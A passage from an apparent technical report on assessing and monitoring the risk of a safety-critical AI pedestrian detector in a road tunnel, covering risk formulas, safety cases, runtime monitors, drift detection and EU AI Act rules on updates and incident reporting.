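These formulas add two risks measured on different scales, since a perfect system would score 0 for domain risk and 1 for competency risk. In the tunnel example, suppose the tests cover the conditions in which 95% of people get onto the carriageway. The domain risk could then be 0.05. Suppose also that the tunnel requires five competencies, such as detecting a person and noticing a dirty lens, and the system has four of them. The competency risk could then be 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, giving a total of 1.30. Stettinger and colleagues don't specify how to measure the size of a domain or put the two risks into the same unit.

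The formulas also leave out the probability and severity of harm. An uncovered 5% counts the same whether pedestrians die in it or drivers only wait at a red light. The total is therefore better understood as a measure of how far use goes beyond the tests. It is still useful because it would rise if the smoke got thicker than in any test, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

The method remains a concept, since Stettinger and colleagues did not use it to assess a real system. They say that experts still need to agree on metrics and thresholds, and that the public should be able to understand both.

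### Safety cases

A safety case presents the conclusion as an argument that a system is acceptably safe, rather than as a score. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) explain its structure for machinery in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*. The top claim is that the system is safe. Narrower claims below it together imply the top claim, and the evidence is at the bottom. The author must state any assumptions that a reasoning step depends on.

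For the tunnel, the top claim could be that missed detections cause at most one collision in 50 years. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people a year get onto the carriageway | Incident records | The records include people who left unhurt |
| The detector misses at most 0.0005 of them in clear air and 0.01 in smoke or glare | 5,990 and 299 crossings without a miss | The actors behave like real people in trouble |
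| At most 30% of them are in smoke or glare | Visibility log | The diversion brings no more lorries |
| At most a quarter of misses end in a collision | Traffic simulation | Drivers obey the lower speed limit |
| An intruder can't replace the picture unnoticed | Attempted break-in by hired testers | Real attackers have no better tools |

The harm calculation connects the first four claims. The fifth supports the top claim separately, so the case can include the attack without giving it an invented probability. If drivers turn out to ignore the speed limit, anyone can see which claim fails and recalculate the result, which they couldn't do from a score of 82 out of 100 alone.

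Wolny and colleagues describe a problem that other researchers found with AMLAS, a popular method for constructing safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS splits a claim that the system is "sufficiently" safe into claims that the training data are sufficient and the model is sufficiently correct. How good the data must be depends on how accurate the model has to be, so an assessor can't judge one claim without the other. Stating claims numerically helps because an assessor can then check, for example, whether the detector misses at most 1 person in 100 below a stated smoke density without first deciding whether the training data were good enough.

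A complete table also doesn't make the top claim certain. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75%.

Wolny and colleagues see a consensus among safety researchers that safety cases are the state of the art for AI, but concede that there is little empirical evidence of their value. They add that many methods in software engineering share this weakness, because good experiments are expensive. Worked examples exist for cars, including one on detecting pedestrians, but in 2025 no detailed case existed for AI in machinery. Following the available guidance also doesn't guarantee that a notified body will accept the argument. Wolny and colleagues propose building a public reference example and inviting people to attack it, which would at least show which arguments survive criticism.

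### When a good total hides a bad result

A common objection to combining results is that a good average can hide one unacceptable risk. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm is almost always right if the events it should detect are rare, but it misses every one of them.

Counting how many objectives a system meets would be no better. The Zurich scheme has 139 objectives, and only two concern safety. A system that failed both could still meet the other 137, or nearly 99%. The scheme doesn't use such a score, but if it did, a customer who saw only the percentage would be badly misled about the system's safety.

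Under Fraunhofer's approach, assessors judge each dimension separately before considering them together. In the emotion recognition trial, the better result for reliability did not make up for the failure on fairness. But the final step allows trade-offs between dimensions, so an assessor could still use one to excuse a serious weakness. Dimensions rated low are also dropped, so several small risks might never be added up.

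A sum like the one Stettinger and colleagues propose hides less than an average, because a low risk can't offset a high one. But each risk may need a stricter limit than the total. The draft European standard on risk management has criteria for both individual risks and the total, and a provider using any of these methods could set both. For the tunnel, the provider could require the system to meet the limit of 0.016 harms a year and a maximum miss rate for children and for wheelchair users, whatever the overall figure is.

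### Counting the same evidence twice

The same 299 crossings in smoke could support separate claims about reliability, robustness and functional safety. Poretschkin and colleagues let the developer document a measure once and refer to it elsewhere, while Brunner and colleagues put requirements for data in one place. Both reduce paperwork, but an assessor can still give the same tests too much weight by counting them once for each claim.

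Suppose one assessor has a 5% doubt about reliability and another has a 5% doubt about robustness, both because the smoke machine may have produced thinner smoke than a burning lorry does. The chance that both conclusions are wrong is close to 5%, because the same fault would undermine both. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would wrongly give 0.25%.

The formulas of Stettinger and colleagues have a similar problem. They offer two ways to draw the boundary of the design domain. If the assessor draws it around the conditions that the tests covered, the safety margin in their formula for boundary risk is 1, and the domain part becomes

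(target domain − design domain) ÷ 1.

This is the same as the domain part of deployment risk. Adding the two together would count the same gap twice, so 5% of uncovered conditions would contribute 10%.

A safety case handles this better if it links each piece of evidence to every claim it supports. The assessor can then remove the smoke crossings and see how much of the argument remains. In the tunnel example, almost no evidence would remain for the miss rate in smoke, which accounts for most of the expected harm.

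### Weights and decimal places

A provider that wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give each dimension. Suppose experts give the tunnel system 90 points for safety, 60 for security, 80 for fairness and 85 for privacy, and the pass mark is 80. With weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the score is 78.5 and the system fails. If the experts move ten percentage points of weight from security to safety, the score is 81.5 and the system passes, even though the tunnel is as dangerous as before.

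Fraunhofer and Zurich use written judgements instead of weights. An assessor who finds good reliability more important than poor security is still weighing them, though, and a reader may find this harder to notice in prose than in a table. A sum without explicit weights gives every term a weight of one, which is also a choice. Wolny and colleagues propose, as future work, developing formal ways to express the uncertainty and strength of an argument.

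The tunnel's estimate of 0.0134 harms a year is also uncertain. If the operator counted 20 people on the carriageway in a single year, the long-run average could plausibly be from 12 to 31 a year. Nobody has measured the 0.2 chance of harm after a miss. It would be 0.4 if drivers ignored the lower speed limit, and perhaps 0.1 if most of them saw the pedestrian in time. Even with the miss rate fixed at 0.00335, the result could be between about 0.004 and 0.04 harms a year. The provider's limit of 0.016 is well inside that range.

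The provider should report the range and work out which figure to improve first. A second year of records would narrow the plausible number of people only slightly, from 12–31 a year to about 14–27. Measuring how many drivers slow down when the speed limit drops would take a few days and could show whether a chance of harm as high as 0.4 is realistic.

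## How is risk estimated while a system is running?

The tunnel provider's estimate of 0.0134 harms a year is an average over clear and smoky conditions. It is little help when a lorry's engine is on fire and one of the cameras has just failed. The system needs a moment-to-moment estimate in that situation. Researchers have built software that makes such estimates for robots and vehicles, but most have tested it only on recordings or in simulation.

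### From observation to response

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes how a computer-controlled machine could manage its own risk. In this approach, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, the system repeatedly observes its surroundings and its own condition, analyses both, plans a response and carries it out.

The analysis combines dynamic risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous the situation is, with dynamic capability assessment, which estimates what the system can still do safely, for example after a sensor fails. The system needs both because the same fault can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another.

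In the tunnel, the estimate could be

current risk = people per hour × miss rate × chance of harm after a miss.

Suppose there is smoke or glare for 5% of the year, or 438 hours, and six of the year's 20 people get onto the carriageway in those hours. That is 0.0137 people an hour, compared with 0.0017 in clear air. If a miss in smoke leads to harm 49% of the time at normal speed, the current risk is

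0.0137 × 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.000067 harms an hour,

or 67 per million hours. If one of ten cameras fails, the miss rate on its stretch rises to 1. The provider might set the system to restrict traffic above 1 harm per million hours and close the tunnel above 100:

| Situation | Harms per million hours | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, all cameras working | 0.08 | Continue |
| Clear air, one camera failed | 17 | Lower the speed limit and call the control room |
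| Smoke or glare, all cameras working | 67 | Lower the speed limit and call the control room |
| Smoke or glare, one camera failed | 730 | Close the tunnel |

The limit for a dangerous hour depends on how many such hours there are, so the provider can't set these limits by spreading its yearly limit evenly over the year. Spread evenly, a limit of 0.016 harms a year allows 1.8 per million hours. Lowering the speed limit in smoke only halves the risk, from 67 to 34 per million hours, so the tunnel would have to close for all 438 hours of smoke, even though the yearly total with the lower speed limit is an acceptable 0.0154.

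Schneider and colleagues mainly want to improve performance without making systems less safe. A system designed for the worst case would keep traffic slow all year. In one of their examples, a baler controls the speed of the tractor pulling it. The baler's maker doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so engineers give each machine a list of safety guarantees and the conditions under which they hold. When the machines connect, the baler checks the conditions and sets a maximum speed. Both steps use simple logic that engineers can verify by conventional means. Estimating the danger of a situation may require AI, so Schneider and colleagues keep simple safeguards as a last layer of defence. They present the whole loop as a vision and say work on integrating its parts is only beginning.

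Software can choose the response in a way that engineers can prove correct. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. It sorts the situation into four levels, from safe to emergency, and chooses the mildest permitted response: continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. Computer-checked proofs show, for example, that the monitor never lets the robot continue normally once the level is above safe. But the proofs take the measured distance, speed and force as given. The monitor can choose the wrong response even when it follows its rules if, for example, a sensor reports that someone is two metres away when she is actually within the robot's reach.

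### Scoring danger beside a robot

Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, calculate a danger score from three indicators, each between 0 and 1. One rises as the person gets closer to the robot. Another depends on how fast the robot moves and whether it is heading towards the person. The last rises as the person's head turns away from the robot. The total is

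(distance + speed + 2 × head direction) ÷ 4.

The method was tested on recordings of two handovers, in which a real robot arm passed an object to a person. In the safe recording the person paid attention, and in the dangerous one the person was distracted and stood too close at the start. The speed indicator peaked at about 0.55 in both, because the robot made the same movement. The head indicator stayed near 0 in the safe recording and near 1 in the dangerous one, and the distance indicator stayed high for longer in the dangerous one.

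The scores fit what happened, but two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, and Katranis and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report how long the calculation takes, and the robot did not react to the scores.

The weights are questionable too. Head direction counts double because it is the only indicator of human behaviour. As a result, an attentive person at the minimum safe distance from a robot approaching at full speed scores 0.5, while a distracted person at the edge of the robot's reach scores at least as high, even if the robot is moving away slowly. Katranis and colleagues themselves advise against relying on a single value.

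Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) recorded six staged scenes with a laser scanner for *LiHRA*, a follow-up data set. Three of the scenes ended in a collision. The scanner took about ten scans a second, so a robot arm moving at one metre per second would travel about 10 centimetres between scans. They also estimated the force on the arm. The collision during a handover produced a clear peak in force, but the other two were less obvious because the arm gave way or stopped before the force got high. The estimates were also off by a few newtons throughout because the calculation left out the weight of the gripper. Developers can use the three collisions to help build a monitor, but three are too few to measure how often it would miss a collision.

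### An alarm tested on real drives

Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, tested a hazard alarm on much more data. They trained it on camera footage from a wheeled off-road robot to recognise when continuing would become dangerous in a human's judgement. The alarm calculates a score twice a second and adds up the evidence:

C = max(0, previous C + z − 3),

where z is how far the score lies above its usual level, in units of its normal variation. Three scores of 5 in a row raise C to 6. After a single score of 5, C falls back to 0 at the next ordinary one. The alarm goes off when C reaches a threshold.

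The table shows the results at five sites that Kang and Seo had not used for training.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazardous events detected | 85 of 142 |
| Best result among nine other methods | 26 of 142 |
| Median delay after the danger began | 3.7 seconds |
| Alarms more than 2 seconds before the human intervened | 64 of 85 |
| False alarms | 7.3 to 12.9 an hour, depending on the site |

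Two sites exceeded the target of ten false alarms an hour. This is unsurprising, because Kang and Seo set each site's threshold from only two minutes of normal driving. At the target rate, two minutes would contain a third of a false alarm on average.

The drives were real, but the alarm did not control the robot. At three of the sites, a person steered by remote control, and Kang and Seo reconstructed the planned path from where the robot later went. A live system would not have that later route, so the results from the two self-driving sites, where the alarm detected 44 of 61 events, are better evidence of how it would perform in use.

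A delay of 3.7 seconds may be acceptable for a slow robot, but in the tunnel a car at 80 km/h covers about 80 metres in that time. Monitors based on language models can take much longer. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports delays of 6 to 51 seconds, averaging 20. Even a fraction of a second can matter. In one driving scenario in *LAVQA* (2025), a monitor with a delay of 300 milliseconds or more detected that risk was rising but did not rate it as high before the collision.

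### Detecting drift

All of the tunnel's risk estimates depend on miss rates that the provider measured earlier. Drift detection looks for signs that those measurements no longer apply. The provider can compare new inputs with old ones, monitor the model's uncertainty, or check the model's answers once the correct answers are known.

To compare inputs, the provider could measure the average brightness of the pictures, or train a second model to tell this month's pictures from those in the acceptance test. If that model does better than guessing, the pictures have changed. But with enough data, these methods can detect even trivial changes. Suppose average brightness rises from 120 to 121 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 20. With 10,000 independent pictures from each period, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons, but it would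 be very unlikely to affect the detector.

The result also depends on which periods the provider compares, since June data may differ from December data every year. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that a drift alarm shows at best that the chosen samples look different, not that drift has occurred.

Real data confirm that inputs can change without causing more failures. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a fraud detector whose inputs changed over time without a statistically significant drop in performance. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted people's incomes became 9.5 percentage points more accurate when the people in the data changed from men to women. In the tunnel, new white lamps would trigger almost any alarm based on comparing brightness, but they might make people easier to detect.

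Failures can also increase without any visible change in the inputs. Suppose the detector ignores people on the tunnel's service walkway, and the operator then decides that the system must close the tunnel for them too, because lorry mirrors overhang the walkway. The pictures look the same as before, but each person the detector ignores on the walkway now counts as a miss. As *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains, no method can detect such a change from the inputs alone. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that attackers can exploit this by keeping their inputs ordinary. For example, an attacker could replay a recording of empty road.

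A change can also go unnoticed if it affects only rare cases. People on the carriageway appear in only about 0.02% of the footage, so if road workers start wearing a different colour, the average picture barely changes. Comparing only pictures of people would be more sensitive, but if the detector selects those pictures, the comparison leaves out everyone the detector misses.

The model's uncertainty is more closely related to its errors than brightness is. If the detector's average confidence in the people it finds falls from 95% to 80%, conditions have probably become harder. But a model can be confidently wrong, like the poisoned detector that learned to ignore people in striped jackets. Schneider and colleagues also say that uncertainty is often so high that a system acting on it would intervene too frequently, and they suggest combining estimates from several moments.

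*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes newer methods for distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. One is to train a second model to estimate the main model's errors. This avoids waiting for the true answers, but the second model may also become unreliable when conditions change.

Checking true outcomes is the most direct method, but a random hour of footage from the tunnel would show a person on the carriageway for less than a second on average. The provider would do better to install a radar and have staff review every clip where the radar registered movement but the detector raised no alarm. The results might take days, so they could not help the person on the road, but the provider could still use them to correct the miss rate.

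### Safety performance indicators

The provider can also monitor the assumptions in its safety case directly. A safety performance indicator is a measurement from operation that is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. The idea comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, distinguish leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones, such as accident counts. The tunnel provider might choose these:

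| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers obey the lower speed limit | Share of vehicles more than 10 km/h above it | 10% on any smoky night |
| Someone watches the screens | Time to answer a weekly test call | 30 seconds |
| About 20 people a year get onto the carriageway | People recorded there per quarter | 10 |
| Missed detections cause at most one collision in 50 years | Collisions after a missed detection | 1 |

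The last indicator is lagging, so someone may already be dead by the time it crosses its threshold. The others can warn earlier, but they can also raise false alarms. If the true average is 20 people a year, the chance of ten or more in a given quarter is about 3%, and the chance of at least one such quarter in a year is about 12%. Crossing this threshold is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the assumption wrong.

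Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also show how indicators could update confidence in a claim automatically. They use the example of a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which had found 95.7% of the cones in its original tests. In a driving simulation, they counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame, and updated their confidence every ten frames. Confidence fell immediately after violations and recovered slowly over frames without them. This makes the method cautious, but the resulting confidence value is not an ordinary statistical probability. The method also relied on the simulator for the position of every cone. On a real road, the system would need a substitute, such as disagreement between a camera and a laser scanner.

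*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links indicators to individual claims, assumptions and pieces of evidence, so a provider can see which part of the argument to reconsider. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* offers companies software that generates monitors from the assumptions in a formal safety argument. This saves work, but the software can't generate a monitor for an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as one about where drivers stop.

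### When the monitor fails too

A common objection to runtime monitoring is that the monitor may fail together with the model. In the Fraunhofer IESE design, the same perception component provides input for both the system's normal function and its risk management. If the tunnel system judged smoke by the contrast in its camera images, a replayed recording would fool both the detector and the smoke monitor.

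The off-road tests provide some evidence of this problem. Kang and Seo found that the other methods did worst where the ground looked passable but sloped dangerously to one side. They attribute much of their alarm's advantage over those methods to hazards that none of the navigation model's own signals revealed. But their alarm depends on the robot's camera, so it can't detect a ditch hidden behind a crest. It also never detected more than about 60% of events at the three remote-controlled sites, however many false alarms they allowed.

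The best solution is to use independent sensors. The tunnel operator could install smoke meters on the walls and connect them through a separate network. Neither a replayed video nor a dirty camera lens would affect them.

The provider can work out how reliable the meters have to be. If they detect all the smoke and glare, the system always lowers the speed limit in time and the expected harm is 0.0154 a year. If they miss a tenth of those hours, the expected harm rises to 0.0169, which is over the limit of 0.016. To stay within the limit, they can miss at most about 4% of those hours. Smoke meters alone may not achieve this because they don't measure glare, so the operator would need light sensors as well. If the sensors detected all of 74 independent and representative episodes, that would support a miss rate below 4% with 95% confidence.

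Another approach is to have the system assume the worst when conditions are uncertain. If a smoke meter stops sending readings, for example, the system can treat the air as smoky. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor "cautious" if it rates risk at least as high as an ideal monitor would. Even an ideal monitor can be wrong, because it relies only on observations, which may not match reality.

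A simulation of cars following other vehicles suggests that a car can act cautiously without making trips much longer. The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calculates in advance how wrong the camera's estimates could be, then uses a measure of risk to choose which of the possible situations the car should act on. It prevented the violation in 73% of 45 scenarios that had previously led to safety violations, and those trips took only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 27%, the calculated error ranges did not fully hold, so a cautious default still depends on knowing how large the errors can be.

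The other main objection is that monitors raise too many false alarms. Ten an hour may be tolerable on a short off-road drive. In the tunnel, that rate would produce 87,600 false alarms a year to protect about 20 people, and the staff would soon mute the monitor. Even a monitor that made one error in a million frames would raise 788 false alarms a year at 25 frames a second. If each one closed the tunnel and 1 in 400 closures injured someone, false alarms would injure about two people a year.

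The system can reduce this harm by responding in steps, as with the failed time-stamp check. A weak signal might only alert the control room, while closing the tunnel would require several seconds of evidence or confirmation from another sensor.

The provider should test the monitor's false-alarm rate before the monitor controls anything. About 110 days in shadow mode without a false alarm would support a rate below ten a year with 95% confidence. The provider must also test how many dangers the monitor catches. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's performance. The third is needed because a monitor that kept the tunnel closed all year would score perfectly on the first two.

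### Control signals and records

The same smoke reading can trigger a lower speed limit tonight and help the provider revise its risk assessment next year. Data used for control must arrive within seconds, and the system needs a safe response if they don't. Records for the assessment can arrive a week late, but they must be complete, dated and hard to alter.

They also call for different reactions. The system should slow traffic at the first clear sign of smoke, but the provider shouldn't retrain the detector because of one bad night. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting on a drop in confidence only if it lasts for a set time or number of observations, to avoid switching back and forth. Waiting would suit retraining but could be dangerous if it delayed an immediate control signal. The researchers expect operators to use live signals to trigger measures such as extra human supervision,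 while regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries with a record of each decision.

A control signal also affects what the records show. If the system slows traffic whenever there is smoke, the log may contain no collisions in smoke, either because slowing works or because smoke was less dangerous than the provider thought. A provider that looked only at the collision record might conclude that the lower speed limit was unnecessary and remove it. The log should therefore also include the estimated risk, the response and the traffic's speed afterwards.

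## What happens to the assessment when a system is updated?

The provider will eventually find a reason in the tunnel's logs to change the detector. Under the AI Act, a change that counts as a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider can release any other update under the existing assessment, but must still manage the risks and monitor the results.

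### The legal test

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets two conditions for a "substantial modification". The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify its intended purpose. A large change can therefore fall outside the definition if the provider planned it, and so can an unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor purpose.

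The definition covers only changes "to an AI system". If the road operator replaces the lamps, the detector may miss more people, but nobody has changed the detector. On a plain reading, new lamps, thicker smoke and newly published attacks don't trigger a new conformity assessment. The provider must still keep the system compliant, but it has to notice any problems these changes cause through its own monitoring.

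The definition applies when compliance "is affected", whereas Recital 128 refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any retraining may affect compliance, but under the definition the provider could test the retrained detector and conclude that compliance was unaffected. The definition is the operative text, but an authority could cite the recital against a provider that had tested very little.

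An update that only makes the system safer probably isn't a "substantial modification" under the Act. The recital ties that term to existing EU product law, which the Commission explains in its "Blue Guide". According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the guide's test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. But an update can reduce one risk and increase another, for example by halving the misses and quadrupling the false alarms.

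The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current deployer. For the tunnel detector, the provider does this assessment itself, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to assess systems). The Blue Guide lets manufacturers keep tests and documents for aspects that the change didn't affect, so after installing a new detection model, the provider would have to repeat the crossings but could keep its measurements of how fast the barriers close.

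If the road operator makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply information and reasonable technical access. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require the operator to tell the original provider about the change, so the provider could keep collecting data from a tunnel without knowing that its detector there has been modified.

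### Changes determined in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The tunnel detector may not qualify for the exception, because the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and this detector changes only when the provider retrains it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) includes periodic retraining in the exception. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since the general definition already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. A cautious provider would document its planned retraining in the detail the exception requires.

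A sentence such as "we will improve the detector regularly" would hardly determine anything. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a more useful model from American medical device regulation, the predetermined change control plan, which specifies the expected changes and the methods for making them safely. The tunnel provider's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the same network on new footage from the same cameras, up to four times a year |
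| Limits | Miss at most 0.0005 of people in clear air and 0.01 in smoke or glare, with separate limits for children and wheelchair users |
| Tests | Replay the 6,289 filmed crossings from the first assessment and stage 300 new ones |
| If a test fails | Keep the old version |
| Not covered | New sensors, a new network design or a new use |

The plan relies on replayed footage because staging all 6,289 crossings again would take about 131 nights of four-hour closures, and doing so for four retrainings a year would take more than 365 nights. The 300 new crossings take about six nights. They can't confirm the low miss rates, but they can expose a detector that has only learned the old footage. If such a detector missed 2% of new people, it would have a 99.8% chance of missing at least one in 300 crossings.

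The limits should refer to the version that the provider originally assessed. Suppose the plan instead let each update raise the miss rate by up to 10% over the previous version. Starting from 0.00145, four such updates could raise it to

0.00145 × 1.1⁴ = 0.0021,

which is more than the acceptance test was meant to allow. CERRE suggests a periodic check of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, but also warns about the extra work.

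A broad plan needs more testing at the start than a narrow one, but fewer assessments later. A provider that expects to change its network design next year might therefore test both the current and new designs now.

### Five updates to the tunnel

The same kind of update can fall on either side of the line, depending on what the provider planned and what its tests show.

| Update | Planned at the first assessment? | Main effect | Likely result |
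|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch for the cameras | Often, as maintenance | Closes a route for intruders | Not substantial |
| New alarm threshold | Within the range the provider tested | Fewer false alarms, more misses | Not substantial within that range, probably substantial beyond it |
| Retraining on footage from one tunnel | If the plan covers it | Different miss rates | Depends on the plan and the tests |
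| Added thermal camera | No | A new kind of input | Probably substantial |
| Timing road workers' breaks | No | A new purpose | Substantial |

**The security patch** is the easiest case if it doesn't change the pictures. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, but a patch that also changes the video compression could affect compliance.

**The new threshold** shows that a setting can matter as much as retraining. CERRE gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants, using the vendor's own settings page. Suppose the road operator raises the detector's alarm threshold, which cuts false alarms from 10 to 4 a year but triples the miss rate in smoke or glare to 0.03. Even if misses in clear air stay the same, the expected harm rises to

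20 × (0.7 × 0.0005 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.245) = 0.045 a year,

nearly three times the limit of 0.016. The provider could simply lock the setting outside the tested range.

**Retraining on local data** may adapt the detector to one tunnel's lamps and walls. It may also change how well the detector works for different groups of people, which CERRE treats as a possible effect on compliance. If the detector is retrained separately for each of 40 tunnels, the provider ends up with 40 different detectors under one product name, and testing one no longer provides much evidence about the others.

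The thermal camera adds a kind of data that the original network never received. CERRE lists this among the changes that can alter a system's risk profile. The provider might argue that the camera reduces risk, but the system could also mistake a hot exhaust for a person. Replacing a broken camera with an identical one would just be maintenance.

A system can have **a new purpose** without any change to its software. If the operator uses the detector to time its road workers' breaks, the use moves from road traffic to employment, another area in Annex III. CERRE thinks one can assume such a shift is substantial. It finds expansion within one listed use harder to judge, for example if the provider starts selling the detector for open motorways. But if the provider's documents specify lit tunnels, a motorway in heavy rain looks like a new purpose.

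Updating one AI system can also make another perform worse, even if the second system has not been changed. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates the risk of an operation, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. A planned update improves the first system for elderly patients but changes what its scores mean. The alarm system then receives inputs outside the range it was tested on and may perform worse, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

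### Waiting for the Commission's guidelines

*Article 96* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

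CERRE wants the guidelines to include examples of changes that count as substantial modifications and changes that don't, as guidance on medical device software already does. It also points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which has a nearly identical definition of the term. Under that draft, the test is whether an update opens new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. This test would help with the camera patch but not with a detector that gets worse at detecting children.

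CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules as far as possible, so that the rules don't discourage providers from improving their systems. Its research series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from that reading of the rules, though CERRE says these companies bear no responsibility for the paper. The concern is reasonable, because a tunnel provider might leave a known weakness in place for a year if every retraining required a new assessment.

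### Post-market monitoring

After the sale, the provider must check whether the system still complies. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, as in the hospital. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and the risk.

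The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, three months before the requirements start to apply to the tunnel. A provider that waits for the template will have little time to arrange data collection with 40 road operators.

The data return to the assessment by replacing its assumptions. The estimate of 0.0154 harms a year assumed 20 people on the carriageway, six of them in smoke or glare. Suppose the log for the first year shows 26 people, 10 of them in smoke or glare. With the same miss rates, the estimate becomes

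16 × 0.0005 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.245 = 0.0253 harms a year,

which is well over the limit. It could still be bad luck, since a tunnel that averages six such people a year would have 10 or more in about one year in 12. Two years with a total of 20 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The provider can slow traffic earlier in smoke while it waits for more data, and should record why it chose to wait.

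A provider can't measure the miss rate from one tunnel's data, but pooling data from many tunnels helps. Forty similar tunnels would have about 800 people on the carriageway each year. Over three years, the provider would expect 3 or 4 misses at the original rate of 0.00145 and 8 at the later rate of 0.00335. That difference is large enough to suggest that the miss rate has risen, but not to confirm it. Pooling works only if the operators look for misses and report them, and if the tunnels run the same version of the system. If each tunnel's system were retrained locally, each version would have data on only about 20 people a year.

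### Serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, without waiting for the next review. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

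| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These are maximum time limits. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system played a part, and it can send an incomplete report first. Under the Digital Omnibus, some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead. However, the rules for systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model exclude safety components like the tunnel detector.

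The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that, under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect causal link is enough to trigger the reporting duty. If a false alarm closes the tunnel and a patient dies in a delayed ambulance, the provider may have to report the death.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Suppose a lorry kills a man whom the detector missed. The provider will want to restore the previous version in all 40 tunnels that night. It should first save the model, settings, logs and video, and tell the authority what it plans to do. Otherwise, nobody may be able to tell whether the update caused the miss.

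When the system fails to detect a person but no harm results, the miss does not meet the definition of a serious incident. Only about one miss in five leads to harm, so a provider that studied only serious incidents would ignore most of its evidence about misses. Article 72 is the better legal basis for collecting data on harmless misses. The European Commission's *Recital 155* also links monitoring to timely corrective action and to the risks of systems that continue to learn.

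### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

A yearly audit can describe a version of the detector that is no longer in use. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI (2026) announced a technical specification, TS 104 008, for continuous auditing-based conformity assessment (CABCA). Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes CABCA as repeated measurement, with evidence collected automatically from the live system. The approach treats change as normal rather than as an interruption to the audit.

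CABCA covers quality, safety, security, transparency and governance. Its central step is turning a general legal requirement into metrics and a machine-readable specification. Software can then collect evidence, compare it with the specification and produce reports. ETSI intends the method for both providers and auditors, so a tunnel provider could run it internally or hire someone else to run it.

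For the tunnel, the provider would first fix the scope: the detector, the cameras, the signals and the software version in each tunnel. It could then translate parts of the Act like this:

| Requirement | Metric | Evidence | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Misses in the filmed crossings | Replay of the footage | Every new version |
| Robustness | Lowest smoke density at which the detector misses a test figure | Pictures with added smoke | Every new version |
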